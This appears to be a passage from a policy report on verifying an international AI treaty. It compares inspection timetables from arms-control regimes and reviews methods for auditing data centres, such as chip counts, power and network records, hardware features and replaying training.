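Most of the delay comes from the argument over the perimeter, which can continue for 72 hours after the inspectors reach the site. The state cannot use the argument to shrink the area, because any perimeter it proposes must include the whole area the accuser asked for. At most declared facilities the perimeter is already settled, and inspectors get in within about 27 hours of landing. The longer timetable applies to undeclared sites, which matter most for detecting covert AI development.

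The inspectors must submit a preliminary report within 72 hours of returning to their office and a final one within 30 days of the inspection's end, which is about 39 days after the first notice. The Council then considers whether a violation has occurred, and it has no deadline for deciding. In the earlier hypothetical example, a site with 100,000 H100-equivalents needed only 29 days to exceed a compute limit.

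Nobody knows whether this timetable would hold in a real dispute. Governments have accused each other of violations, but none is publicly known to have requested a challenge inspection. Logistics are not the obstacle. The International Peace Institute (2017) found that the OPCW can send a team to investigate an alleged use of chemical weapons in under 24 hours, because it has a permanent inspection division with its own staff and funding. An AI inspectorate that had to recruit experts after each request would lose weeks before the treaty's deadlines began to run.

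### Nuclear inspections and the test ban

The IAEA's strongest general right of access comes from the Additional Protocol, a voluntary supplementary agreement between the agency and a state. Under Article 4, the agency must give at least 24 hours' written notice. If its inspectors are already visiting a nuclear site and want to see another building there, it can give two hours' notice, or less in exceptional cases. This is much faster than the timetable for chemical inspections, but it works best at places the state has declared. Elsewhere, inspectors may ask to take environmental samples, and a state that is unable to admit them can offer a neighbouring location or another way to answer their question. The protocol sets no deadline for resolving a dispute over whether the offer is adequate.

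The 2015 nuclear deal between Iran, six major powers and the European Union filled that gap. If the IAEA suspected undeclared nuclear work and Iran's explanations did not satisfy it, the agency could request access to the site. The two sides then had 14 days to agree on how to resolve the concern. If they failed, a joint commission had 7 days to decide what Iran should do, by at least five votes out of eight, and Iran had 3 days to do it, for a total of 24 days. Iran, Russia and China could not block a decision, because the United States, Britain, France, Germany and the EU held the other five seats. The deal has since collapsed and UN sanctions on Iran have returned, but its schedule is still a useful model because it set a deadline after which further delay was a breach. The schedule also left a loophole, because the 24 days started only with the formal request for access, and the exchange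 of explanations before it had no time limit.

Under the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which is not in force, at least 30 of the 51 members of the Executive Council would have to approve an inspection request within 96 hours, and the team would have to arrive within six days of the request. It could then search up to 1,000 square kilometres for 60 days, and for another 70 if the Council agreed. The accused state would hear of the request within hours and have most of a week to prepare. The negotiators could accept this delay because no government can remove the underground cavity that a nuclear explosion leaves.

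| Regime | Who decides | Longest wait before entry | Length of stay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical Weapons Convention, challenge inspection | Any member, unless three quarters of the Council object | 120 hours after notice, if the team lands on schedule | 84 hours, or longer if the state agrees |
| IAEA Additional Protocol | The IAEA | 24 hours' notice, or 2 hours or less during a visit to the same site; no deadline if the state disputes access | No fixed limit |
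| Iran deal of 2015 (collapsed) | The IAEA, with disputes going to a commission | 24 days after the request for access | No fixed limit |
| Test-ban treaty (not in force) | 30 of 51 Council members | 6 days from request to arrival in the country, plus travel to the area | 60 days, plus up to 70 more |

The voting rules may matter more than the time limits. An accused state can stop a chemical weapons inspection only if 31 Council members vote against it. Under the test-ban treaty, it would need only 22 members to abstain or vote no. A powerful state could probably find 22 governments that preferred not to take sides.

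### The draft AI agreement

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a draft treaty that MIRI researchers published in November 2025, borrows challenge inspections from the Chemical Weapons Convention and speeds them up. Any party with credible information about forbidden AI work can request an inspection. An Executive Council, initially consisting of the United States and China, decides whether to call for one. If it does, the state has 24 hours to open the site. During that time, other parties may keep the site under surveillance, and their officials may search any person or vehicle leaving it.

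The inspectors come from lists that both the accuser and the inspected state have approved in advance, and they may report only information relevant to the agreement. No state has to accept more than 20 challenge inspections a year. A party that wants an explanation before an inspection can require the other state to provide one within five days, half the time the Chemical Weapons Convention allows. The drafters suspect that even five days may be too long for AI.

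The draft would also make access easier before any dispute arises. States would have to move every cluster of more than 16 H100-equivalents into declared facilities. The drafters suggest that inspectors should be able to reach any of these facilities within 12 hours from an airport with scheduled international flights.

The draft's weak point is that the Council acts only by consensus, and no rule excludes a member from decisions about its own territory. The United States and China, the two countries most able to run a large secret programme, could therefore each veto an inspection of themselves. The Chemical Weapons Convention excludes the accused state from the decision, but on a Council with only two members, that would leave the other to decide alone. Each could then order up to 20 inspections a year in the other's territory, which neither is likely to accept. A larger Council would make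 exclusion workable, but the drafters want to keep it small so that it can act quickly. They rely instead on each power's intelligence services to watch the other.

The draft's article on inspections sets no specific penalty for refusing one, so a refusal would fall under the general enforcement rules. These allow the Council to demand extra monitoring, require a state to give up hardware, call for sanctions or recommend "Protective Actions". Protective Actions range from cyber sabotage to military attacks on AI hardware. Finding a violation would again require consensus, so the same veto applies. As a last resort, a single party with credible evidence could take Protective Actions without waiting for the Council, but it would have to justify them afterwards. If the vote is deadlocked, a worried government can only impose its own sanctions or use force, and neither depends on an impartial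 finding.

A treaty deadline makes further delay a breach that other states can punish, but it cannot force a state to let inspectors in. A government close to a decisive advance might choose to accept the penalty for refusing inspectors if it would lose the programme by admitting them.

### What a state could remove or erase in the meantime

Uranium is hard to clean up. Its most common isotope has a half-life of about 4.5 billion years, and microscopic particles lodge in cracks, filters and soil. In 2008, inspectors found uranium particles at a site in Syria that had been bombed and bulldozed. Defenders of the Iran deal relied on this persistence when they argued that 24 days would not be enough to hide nuclear work. Chemical weapons break down into other compounds, which the Chemical Weapons Convention also allows inspectors to test for.

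Some physical evidence fades quickly. Xenon-133, a radioactive gas that can seep from an underground nuclear test, has a half-life of a little over five days. About half of it would remain after a six-day delay, and about 4% after 24 days. Inspectors could correct for this loss because they know the rate of decay, but they could not make a similar correction for a deleted file.

A state could hide a model even within the two hours' notice that the IAEA gives when its inspectors are already visiting a site. Suppose the model has a trillion weights of two bytes each (both figures are invented). The file is then two terabytes, which fits on a pocket-sized drive and takes 33 minutes to copy at one gigabyte a second. If the data centre encrypts its disks, destroying the key makes the original unreadable almost at once, and switching off the chips erases anything left in their own memory. A longer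 delay would mainly give the state time to start an innocent program and rehearse the staff.

Under the chemical convention, inspectors at the gate may examine lorries leaving the site, but not people or their private cars. This exemption is sensible for items like reactor vessels, which are too large to leave that way, but it would miss a technician carrying out files. The MIRI draft closes this gap by allowing officials to search people as well, though a search at the gate can't stop someone from sending a file over a network.

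Chips take longer to hide. The H100 usually comes in servers of eight, so a site with 100,000 of them has 12,500 servers. If 50 crews worked around the clock, and each took half an hour to disconnect a server and load it onto a lorry (again, invented figures), they would remove 800 chips an hour. They would empty a site with 10,000 chips in 12.5 hours, about when chemical inspectors would be landing. The larger site would take 125 hours, slightly more than the 120 hours before inspectors could enter, and from hour 48 the lorries would have to pass the inspectors. In the draft's 24 hours, the crews could remove at most 19,200 chips, even if nobody was watching the gate.

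A state's ability to erase data before inspectors arrive is a strong argument for banning undeclared clusters as well as forbidden training. If the treaty requires states to declare every cluster above a certain size, an inspector who finds 10,000 chips in an undeclared building has found a violation, even if every disk is blank. The chips are then physical evidence, as uranium dust is in a nuclear inspection. The rule does not help with a declared data centre that secretly runs a forbidden job, or with a weapon whose only illegal part is its software. In those cases inspectors need copies of the data that the state could not access after it received notice.

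### Managed access and the Menzingen trial

Managed access lets a state restrict what inspectors see after they enter a site. Under the chemical convention, the state may protect unrelated secrets by removing papers from offices, covering equipment and limiting the analysis of samples to whether certain chemicals are present. It may also let inspectors enter only a certain number of buildings, which they pick at random. In return, it must make every reasonable effort to show that whatever it hid was not part of a violation, for example by lifting part of a cover or letting an inspector look into a room from the doorway.

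The list also allows the state to cover its computers, log them off and switch off devices that display data. These measures do little to hinder a chemical inspector, because the evidence is in the pipes and tanks, but they could end the inspection of a data centre. Negotiators of an AI treaty could therefore adopt the principle of managed access but would need their own list of what a state may hide.

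UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, tested a form of managed access at a military site in Switzerland. According to *Menzingen Verification Experiment* (Podvig, 2023), inspections that measure warheads are very hard to negotiate because governments keep the design and number of their nuclear weapons secret. The researchers asked whether inspectors could instead confirm that a storage site contained no nuclear weapons. In their scenario, states had agreed to move these weapons away from the bases that house the aircraft and missiles that can deliver them.

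The organisers of a practice inspection near Menzingen wrote a model protocol for what the inspectors could do, based partly on New START, a treaty between the United States and Russia, and on the treaty limiting conventional forces in Europe. They also obtained satellite images of the site in advance. On 8 March 2023 the inspection team visited the site, a former air-defence base that stood in for a nuclear storage site. To confirm that objects there were not nuclear, the team used two kinds of radiation measurement, including measurement with active sources, which send radiation into an object so that a detector can record the response.

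The report concludes that the trial demonstrated the approach in practice and gave insight into the difficulties of working on site. The approach protects secrets because measuring a crate that contains no warhead cannot reveal how a warhead is built. But the hosts had volunteered, supported the project and had no nuclear weapons to protect. The trial therefore shows that such a procedure can be carried out at a military site, but not that it would defeat a state determined to cheat.

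If a state refuses to open a hall on a military base, inspectors could try to confirm that it contains no large cluster of AI chips, perhaps by checking how much power the hall can receive. They would learn nothing about the radar or code-breaking equipment inside. That would not work if the hall contains thousands of chips that the state is allowed to have, because the same chips could run a permitted job or a forbidden one. Inspectors would then have to ask about the work itself, which the army wants to hide.

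### Whether better inspection always exposes more

Daley argues in War on the Rocks, a US publication on defence and foreign policy, that this conflict is built into AI verification and that better technology can make it worse. The essay starts with the test-ban talks of early 1963. Seismometers could not always distinguish an underground nuclear test from an earthquake, so a complete ban required visits to suspicious sites. Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev offered three inspections a year, but Washington wanted seven.

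No expert had calculated either number. In Daley's account, each reflected how much uncertainty a government would accept, given that every visit reassured one side and gave it a chance to spy. The talks failed because the two sides disagreed about procedures and wording as well as whether to allow three or seven visits. The treaty they signed later that year left out underground tests, the ones that required inspectors.

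Daley then imagines an agreement under which the United States and China declare every training run above a compute limit and allow it to be monitored. To check that a run stayed below the limit, a monitor might want to know how many chips the site has, how they are connected, how busy they are and what the training job involves. The answers would also show how quickly the country could mobilize its computing power and which data centres work for its armed forces. Even totals alone could reveal how often a laboratory runs experiments. A rival could also keep the data and analyse them years later with better AI, so a government has to consider what its disclosures may reveal later.

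Optimists argue that new methods let states verify more with less intrusion. Satellites let inspectors observe a site without entering it, and future chips could use cryptography to certify how they were used without disclosing the training process. Part of this could work through cryptographic fingerprints. A fingerprint is a short number calculated from a file. Changing the file changes the number, but nobody can reconstruct the file from the number alone. If a data centre sent the inspectorate a fingerprint of its activity log every hour, the inspectorate would learn almost nothing from it. Months later, inspectors could ask for the log of a particular hour, recalculate the fingerprint and see whether anyone had altered the file. If the operator had wiped the logs after receiving notice of an inspection, it would have no files to match the fingerprints and would have to explain why.

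Fingerprints would greatly reduce what a state gains by delaying inspectors at a declared site. They would not reveal that a log was false when the operator wrote it, and a hidden site would not send any. Daley accepts that such tools are promising and wants monitoring channels that give inspectors the answer they need without exposing the secrets behind it, and that let the inspected state check what the inspectors collected, kept and passed on. Daley considers it still conjecture whether this can work against a government with the resources to defeat it.

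The reply seems strongest for routine monitoring, where both sides can agree in advance on the few numbers that leave the building. A challenge inspection is harder to limit this way because the inspectors suspect that the state has lied and cannot know beforehand which record would prove it.

### Inspections as a backstop

Inspectors already at a site do not have to ask for access. Under a 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, thirty American inspectors lived beside a Soviet missile factory in Votkinsk and watched every truck that left, while Soviet inspectors did the same at a plant in Utah. The arrangement lasted thirteen years. *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?*, by Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, describes it as one of several existing models for an AI inspectorate. The article came out of a two-day event in April 2026, where about 60 people searched arms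 control data from Uppsala University's Alva Myrdal Centre for lessons about AI. The data cover 99 provisions for checking compliance, in treaties from 1959 to 2015.

In bilateral treaties, the two states nearly always inspect each other. *Who Watches?*, a paper by Chennery, Rakhmatulla and colleagues from the same event, finds this in 58 of 61 provisions. In treaties with more members, an international organization does the inspecting in 47% of cases. Such organizations carry out the inspections under 9 of the 13 challenge-inspection provisions, but under only 21% of all provisions. Chennery and colleagues take this as a sign that an institution's credibility matters when one state accuses another. The pattern could also arise because challenge inspections and international organizations are both typical of large treaties.

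Andersson Sundén and colleagues also found that organizations use remote monitoring eight to nine times as often as states that inspect each other. The IAEA, for instance, continuously monitors declared facilities with cameras and seals. The researchers recommend that AI verification also rely mainly on remote monitoring, with on-site inspection as a backup. A global network would continuously collect data on electricity, chip exports and the use of cloud services. Inspectors would visit when the data looked anomalous or a state asked them to, and would make routine visits to the most important sites.

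This would help with delay, because the state could not alter or withhold a record that had already left the country when the notice arrived. It would help less with an undeclared site, since much of the electricity data would come from utilities that the suspect state controls. The evidence for the design is also thin, because the researchers counted what treaties contain, so a right that no state has ever used counts as much as one that inspectors use every week. Chennery and colleagues also disagree about the order of events, and would start with bilateral agreements under which governments oversee laboratories while states prepare a larger inspectorate.

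Andersson Sundén and colleagues observe that states tend not to request a challenge inspection when the suspect's patron is a great power. In the most original part of the proposal, they would therefore let an anomaly in the monitoring data trigger an inspection automatically, without any government having to make an accusation. That would also avoid the veto in the MIRI draft. States would still have to agree beforehand on how large an anomaly must be to trigger an inspection, and a government that expected to be inspected would have good reason to argue for a high threshold.

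## What inspectors can measure in a data centre

Inspectors inside a data centre can count its chips within days using existing technology. To reconstruct what the chips have computed, they need either records, which the state may have falsified, or measuring devices installed before the suspicious work began.

According to *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, inspectors would have to check that the state described its large computations truthfully, that those computations complied with the rules, that its known data centres did no other large computations, and that it has no hidden data centres. A violator will cheat wherever checking is weakest, so one poor check can let a violation through even if the others are good.

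The study proposes six "layers" of verification, each of which could in principle check all of these claims by itself:

- Security features inside AI chips would give the most detailed view of the work, but attackers have often broken such features.
- Network taps, which copy data passing between chips, could be added to existing equipment, but the strongest versions need redesigned hardware.
- Sensors that measure physical signs such as power draw could also be added later, but scientists have yet to solve several problems in interpreting the readings.
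- Whistleblower programmes are nearly ready, but depend on someone being willing to talk.
- Staff interviews are equally simple, but depend on how well people lie.
- National intelligence agencies can work without the state's permission, but outsiders cannot easily check their conclusions.

### Counting and identifying the chips

*Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) gives the most detailed procedure for a visit. The procedure is meant to check that exported American chips stay with their approved buyers, but a treaty inspectorate could follow the same steps. Before the visit, the owner supplies an inventory with serial numbers, a map of the racks (the cabinets that hold the servers), shipping records and the names of the staff who will escort the inspectors. At the site, the inspectors choose chips at random, read their serial numbers and compare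 them with the inventory. They also take photographs that record the time and place, then write a report listing any discrepancies.

Serial numbers can be faked. In 2026 US prosecutors charged three men affiliated with the server maker Super Micro over an alleged scheme to smuggle chips to China. According to the indictment, the real servers had already gone, and inspectors were meant to see non-working replicas with the manufacturer's labels and serial-number stickers. One defendant allegedly posed as an assistant from a local law firm during the inspection. Avellar and Grunewald therefore want inspectors to verify escorts' identities, examine labels for tampering and confirm the equipment works.

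A stronger test is to switch the chip on and check its identity. The manufacturer puts a secret key in each H100. The inspector's computer sends the chip a random number, the chip signs it with the key, and the inspector checks the signature against the manufacturer's records. A dummy server would fail, but someone who had extracted the key from a real chip could imitate that chip.

### How many chips to check

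Testing every chip at a large site would take too long, so inspectors test a random sample. Let f be the share of irregular chips, such as replicas or chips missing from their listed position. One randomly chosen chip is in order with probability 1 − f, and n randomly chosen chips are all in order with probability (1 − f)ⁿ. If inspectors want a chance c of finding at least one irregular chip, the number they need is:

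n = ln(1 − c) ÷ ln(1 − f)

If 1% of chips are irregular, inspectors need to check 299 chips to have a 95% chance of finding at least one irregular chip. This is ln(0.05) ÷ ln(0.99) = 298.1, rounded up, where ln is the natural logarithm. The number is the same for 20,000 chips as for 100,000, because the formula does not include the size of the site. At a very small site slightly fewer are enough, about 260 out of 1,000.

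A larger violation can go undetected at a larger site, because 1% of 100,000 chips is 1,000 chips. To find 100 irregular chips there with the same confidence, inspectors would have to test nearly 3,000. They also have to spread the sample across many servers, because a state that removes chips will probably remove whole servers of eight. Testing all eight chips in 37 servers would reveal far less than testing one chip in each of 299 servers.

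The calculation assumes that every chip has the same chance of selection. The state should hand over its inventory before the inspectors select chips at random, and its escorts should take the inspectors to each chosen server within minutes, before anyone can prepare it. If the state closes a tenth of the racks to inspectors, it can put every irregular chip there, and a perfect result from the rest would not be evidence that it has none.

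The inventory must also be complete. Checking a sample of chips from the list can reveal that a listed chip is missing, but not that the state left a chip off the list. Inspectors therefore also need to choose positions in the building at random and check that any chips there are listed. Neither check can detect chips in another building.

Some mismatches between the inventory and the installed chips are due to repairs. Avellar and Grunewald cite a study of 1,056 AI chips at an American supercomputing centre, where staff replaced about 0.45% of the chips a year. At that rate, a sample of 299 chips would contain one or two that did not match a year-old inventory. Inspectors should ask for the repair record before they treat a mismatch as a violation.

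Inspectors who are refused entry to a building could ask the state to send them chips instead. Avellar and Grunewald suggest picking serial numbers at random and giving the owner 24 to 48 hours to ship the matching chips to a nearby embassy or similar office. The short deadline makes it hard to fetch a chip from another country. A state could still use the chips for forbidden work until the request arrived, as long as it kept them in the right country.

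### Checking the building against its plans

Inspectors also need to check whether the building contains rooms the owner has not declared. They can walk through it with the rack map, measure the halls, and follow the heavy cables from the transformers and the pipes from the chillers. If the plans show 40 MW of equipment but the cables and cooling could support 60 MW (invented figures), the other 20 MW could supply a hidden hall with about 10,000 H100s. It could also be spare capacity, which careful owners install in case something fails, so the inspectors would have to see where the cables end.

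This check works even with a poor inventory. Avellar and Grunewald point out that an inspector who knows only roughly how many chips should be at a site can still recognize a building that is too small to hold them. The check works badly if the state closes part of the building, because even a large cluster takes up little floor space.

Before leaving, inspectors can take steps to keep the counted chips in place. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* suggests security cameras. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) points to the seals that the IAEA puts on nuclear material, which have unique identifiers and show whether anyone has opened them. Seals would be awkward in a data centre because, at the replacement rate just mentioned, a site with 100,000 chips replaces more than one a day, and someone would have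 to supervise each repair.

Cameras need protection too, because AI can now generate convincing fake live video of an ordinary server hall. Avellar and Grunewald propose placing each camera within view of another and adding laser scanners of a type nuclear inspectors use to detect movement around guarded objects. A state would then have to deceive several systems at once.

### Power and network records

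A data centre's electricity meter shows roughly how much computing its chips have done. Inspectors can compare the readings with the electricity that the state's declared jobs would have used, and convert the difference into an approximate number of operations. Wasil and colleagues expect this to catch only large violations unless the measurements become more precise.

Inspectors cannot tell from electricity use what the chips were calculating. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, reviewed 20 proposed methods and found no published study of how often power readings from other work, such as climate simulation, would be mistaken for AI training. Small training runs can also be impossible to detect in the power readings of a big site. The language model BLOOM used about 3,600 kilowatt-hours a day during training, an average of 150 kilowatts. At a site that draws 150 megawatts,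 a 1% measurement error could hide ten such runs.

Network records help inspectors tell training from ordinary use. During training, chips constantly exchange corrections to the model's weights, while a model that answers questions mainly sends and receives text. The essay *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* puts the capacity of the fast links between racks at about 400 gigabytes a second, far more than text requires. Inspectors can see on a first visit whether a site has such links, and they can ask for traffic logs to learn how heavily the site used them.

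Software can combine these signs to recognize AI training. Ansari reports that classifiers did so with 95% accuracy across ten types of model, using data on power, network traffic and chip activity. The data came from a real computing cluster, but its users had no reason to disguise their work, and nobody has systematically tested the classifiers against people who are trying to. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* predicts that classification will be difficult against a determined state. It would be easier if inspectors could briefly use the site's code, because they could run the declared programs themselves and record the signs each one normally produces. Even a perfect classifier of this kind would show only that training was taking place, which may be permitted.

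The study also describes "compute accounting", which combines all these records. Inspectors multiply the number of chips by the hours in the period, subtract the chip-hours they have confirmed as permitted work, and check whether the remainder is enough for a violation. A site with 10,000 H100s has 7.2 million chip-hours in 30 days. If inspectors confirm 95% of them, the rest could provide about 5 × 10²³ operations at the speed assumed in the earlier invented example, which is 0.5% of a 10²⁶ limit.

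At a site with 100,000 H100s, an unexplained 5% over a year could provide about 6 × 10²⁵ operations, well over half the limit. Inspectors would therefore need more precise accounts at the largest sites. They would also need records that the state could not rewrite. Wasil and colleagues think data centre inspections can probably detect forbidden training only if the chips themselves keep activity logs.

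### Chip security features and attached devices

Current chips can provide some of this evidence. Ansari notes that the H100 already has counters for operations, memory use and data traffic. An inspector could read them on a first visit. However, engineers designed them to find faults, and an owner can access them through the chip's built-in software. A counter that could resist tampering by a state would need new hardware.

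Two existing security features could help inspectors. Secure boot aims to ensure that a chip starts only with approved system software, which could then record every job. Confidential computing lets two parties run an agreed program on secret data. Inspectors could use it to test a model without seeing its weights, and the state could not alter the result. A chip with both features could issue a signed certificate that it had produced a specific model from specific code and data.

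*Verifying International Agreements on AI* reports that developers have released a limited version of such certificates, and that the UK's AI Security Institute has used confidential computing in a trial of confidential safety tests. But according to Ansari, existing versions do not yet work across several AI chips, and a large training run uses thousands.

The security of these features is also doubtful. In 2020 a graduate student with a laptop broke an Intel security module that had a high security certification. Manufacturers usually cannot fix a hardware flaw in a finished chip, and replacing four million chips at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

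Chips can also help establish their location between visits. A server at a known place sends the chip a message and times the reply. Since light travels 300 kilometres in a millisecond, a chip that replies within one millisecond can be no more than 150 kilometres away. Avellar and Grunewald report that a rudimentary version of this method has worked on H100s and that Nvidia is developing its own. Because a state could try to falsify the timing or take control of a server, they recommend dense networks of servers and a register of where each chip should be.

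Devices outside the chips would avoid some of these weaknesses. A network tap could record a random sample of the data passing between servers, which inspectors could compare with the declared work. Sensors could measure each chip's power draw, temperature and electromagnetic emissions. A secret job would take time and electricity, so the declared jobs would seem too slow or the chips would use more power than those jobs need.

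The state would also have reason to distrust such devices, because they could hide equipment for spying or sabotage. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* proposes that all parties use the same simple, public design, watch its manufacture and take a random sample of devices apart. Another design, FlexHEG, would connect a secure processor to each AI chip and put both in an enclosure that destroys the chip if someone opens it. The processor could save copies of the chip's memory and compare them with the declared job.

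Inspectors could also restrict the network so that large training runs become impractical. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* gives the example of groups of 128 chips with fast connections to each other but only a slow connection to the outside. Models running on these chips could still answer users' questions. According to *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?*, governments with a year's notice could securely remove the fast cables or limit traffic to about 100 kilobytes a second. But the paper adds that such limits alone might barely slow reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error, because this type of training needs much less communication.

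Any permanent device needs someone to look after it. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* would allow inspectors to stay at declared sites and monitor their chips continuously. It compares this with American meat production, where producers may not slaughter animals unless government inspectors are on site.

### Saved snapshots and re-running part of the work

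Developers regularly save a model's weights during a training run, and inspectors can use these snapshots to test whether the run happened as the state claims. The state hands over its code, training data and snapshots. Preferably, it will also have sent the inspectorate a cryptographic fingerprint of each snapshot when it was saved. Inspectors choose some intervals between snapshots at random and repeat the training from the start of each. If the result approximately matches the next snapshot, the state's account of that interval is probably true.

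The state will not want to give its weights to a rival, and inspectors will not trust a computer the state controls. Inspectors would therefore repeat the work in a data centre that both sides have secured, where large amounts of data can enter but only a short answer, such as pass or fail, can leave. No such centre exists for this purpose, and *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* calls building one "a tall order".

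The sampling formula can also be used to estimate how long this test would take. As an invented example, suppose a state declares a run of 10²⁶ operations, divided into 10,000 equal intervals, and the shared data centre has 1,000 H100s. Repeating one interval would take about seven hours. If the state falsified a tenth of the intervals, inspectors would need to repeat 29 for a 95% chance of finding a false one, which would take about eight days. If it falsified 1%, they would need to repeat 299, which would take 87 days. Shorter intervals would speed up the test but require more snapshots. With the two-terabyte model assumed earlier, 10,000 snapshots already take up 20,000 terabytes.

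A successful test confirms the declared run but does not rule out another one. It is mainly useful for compute accounting, where inspectors can subtract a confirmed run's chip-hours. A state might also pass the test without doing the training, by constructing false snapshots. Ansari classifies this whole group of methods as still needing research.

Inspectors could check a model's answers in a similar way, by giving the declared model the same questions and comparing the results. The comparison is inexact because small differences in how chips round numbers can change an answer. According to *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?*, prototypes leave about 1% of the output unexplained, and a state could hide other data in that margin. The essay argues that inspectors would have to reduce the unexplained share below 0.01%, or account for more than 95% of the computation in some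 other way, to be confident of substantially slowing secret training. Its author knew of no prototype that had reached either threshold, but later became more optimistic and expected some to do so within months.

It also describes a memory test in which inspectors have the chips fill their spare memory with numbers that take some effort to compute, then ask for a few of them at random. A chip can answer quickly only if it has stored the numbers, and storing them leaves no room for a secret model. To be reliable, the test has to cover more than 99.99% of the memory, which may be impractical, according to the essay.

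### Fingerprints of all data entering and leaving

A trained model is of little use to an army if neither the model nor its answers can leave the building. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes a device that would check everything passing through a data centre's external connections.

All cables out of the data centre would run through a device that fingerprints the traffic, so inspectors would not have to rely on the operator's logs. When inspectors asked for a batch of data, the state would send it to a secure computing centre, which would check it against the recorded fingerprint and repeat the computation that supposedly produced it.

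The device is designed so that neither side has to trust the other's processors. Optical splitters divide the light in the cables, so each side gets its own copy of the signal and can check what the device does. The device also changes details that could carry a hidden message, such as the exact timing of data packets. It replaces some of these details with random numbers that both sides helped to generate.

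The small variation in a model's answers is again the weak point. In Cankaya and colleagues' worst case, a cluster of 200,000 chips could hide about 40 megabits a second in its ordinary output, enough to smuggle out a one-terabyte model in under three days. They think developers can remove much of this variation, and cite software released by DeepSeek that produces the same answer every time. The device would also miss a technician carrying a drive out of the building. It could not directly detect secret work whose results stayed inside, and a military order based on that work might be only a few words long.

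This design has so far been run only as a software simulation, which handled about 39 megabits a second. A single typical external link carries 100 gigabits a second, about 2,500 times as much. Other teams have built hardware that rewrites traffic at that speed, so the parts seem feasible, but nobody has yet tested them together in a data centre.

### Interviews with staff

Employees can explain records that would otherwise take weeks to interpret. Inspectors would interview them separately, ask each the same factual questions, and compare the answers with one another and with the logs. Useful questions are about details that a false story may not cover, such as who was on duty when a large job failed or why a hall needed new cables.

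Choosing interviewees at random would be inefficient. If 2% of the staff know about a forbidden project, inspectors need 149 random interviews for a 95% chance of reaching at least one of them. Inspectors would do better to start with the staff who schedule jobs, manage the network and replace faulty chips, because a large secret run would be difficult to hide from them.

Someone who knows about a covert project may still lie, especially if the government threatens their family. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* therefore says it is unclear how effective interviews are, and warns that better lie detectors would be open to abuse. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* says interviews are likely to be effective and cites strong precedents. The difference probably depends on how many people know about the project. Wasil and colleagues support regular interviews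 because a state can block employees from contacting an inspectorate. Interviewing everyone also draws less attention to a potential whistleblower.

### Which methods are ready

Inspectors could use only some of these methods on a first visit to an unprepared site. The others need equipment in place before the suspicious work starts, so they are useless at an undeclared site.

| Method | Usable on a first visit? | Evidence that it works |
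|---|---|---|
| Counting chips and reading serial numbers | Yes | Established practice in export controls |
| Comparing the building with its plans | Yes | Needs no new technology |
| Cryptographic proof of a chip's identity | Yes, if the chip has the feature | Works on real chips, but attackers have broken similar features |
| Power and network records | Yes, if the state kept honest records | Tested on a real cluster, without users who tried to deceive |
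| Interviews | Yes | Long used in other fields; success uncertain |
| Location from signal delay | No | Rudimentary prototype on H100s |
| Network taps, sensors and secure processors | No | Mostly designs on paper |
| Re-running training | Only with saved snapshots and a shared data centre | Still needs research |
| Re-running a model's answers | No | Prototypes leave about 1% unexplained |
| Fingerprints of all external traffic | No | Software simulation |

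The time needed to develop the missing equipment is uncertain. Harack, Trager and colleagues at Oxford give the broadest assessment in *Verification for International AI Governance*, which covers several types of agreement. They conclude that states cannot verify rules on data-centre computations today but could after five years of serious effort. For AI-enabled weapons, they expect verification to improve only from "very limited" to "limited" in that time.

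Their forecast is cautious in some ways. They assume that developers can spread training over many small data centres with little loss, that algorithms improve quickly, that armies and intelligence agencies use AI for secret work, and that a treaty covers this secret work too. But the five years start only when governments make a serious effort, which would include installing special hardware in data centres and building a data centre that all sides can verify.

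| Source | Ready now or soon | Takes longer | Main assumptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* | Chip counts and cameras, immediately | One FlexHEG design: under two years to design and test, then installation. Most other methods: years of research | Strong political will, physical access, and a well-resourced state that cheats |
| *Verifying International Agreements on AI* | Interviews and whistleblower programmes, with relatively little preparation | Chip features, taps and sensors: after substantial progress on open research problems | Violations that use thousands of chips for months |
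| Harack and colleagues | Satellite images and other checks from outside | Rules on data-centre computations: five years | Serious effort, under the pessimistic conditions above |
| Ansari | Physical inspections and rough power monitoring | Metering built into chips: 18 months to 4 years of development, then 4 years to spread | Leading chip companies do the work |
| Cankaya and colleagues | None | Demonstration device: a small team for a few months | Guards block every other route out of the building |
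| *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* | None | Removing fast cables or limiting traffic: one year | Sites need only run models, not train them |
| Avellar and Grunewald | On-site inspections | Location checks and other new methods: about one year | Export controls, with help from private companies |

The estimates are more consistent than they look, because the short ones are mostly for counting chips, locating them or building a demonstration, while the long ones are for proving what chips at many sites have calculated. Even the faster route in Ansari's figures, with 18 months of development followed by four years of replacement, would take five and a half years, close to the Oxford forecast. Governments that signed a ban tomorrow would have to rely on chip counts, records and interviews for several years.

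### How long an inspection would take

There seems to be no published estimate of how long inspecting an AI data centre would take. The rough estimate below uses invented working times. It assumes a declared site with 100,000 H100s in 12,500 servers, a cooperative host, and 20 inspectors working in pairs for ten hours a day.

| Step | Assumed work | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Checking documents and escorts | Whole team | 1 day |
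| Checking two samples of 299 servers, one from the list and one from the floor | Five pairs, 20 minutes per server | 4 days |
| Checking the building and copying records | Two pairs | The same 4 days |
| Interviewing 60 employees | Three pairs, two hours each | The same 4 days |
| Analysing the records elsewhere | Specialists | 2 to 4 weeks |
| Repeating 29 to 299 intervals of training | Shared data centre with 1,000 H100s | 8 to 87 days, during and after the analysis |

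The team would leave after five days and have its technical results about three weeks to three months after arriving. The 84 hours that the Chemical Weapons Convention allows for a challenge inspection would be enough only if the team worked in shifts. Missing logs or an uncooperative host could delay everything. Repeating the training would be impossible until the shared data centre existed.

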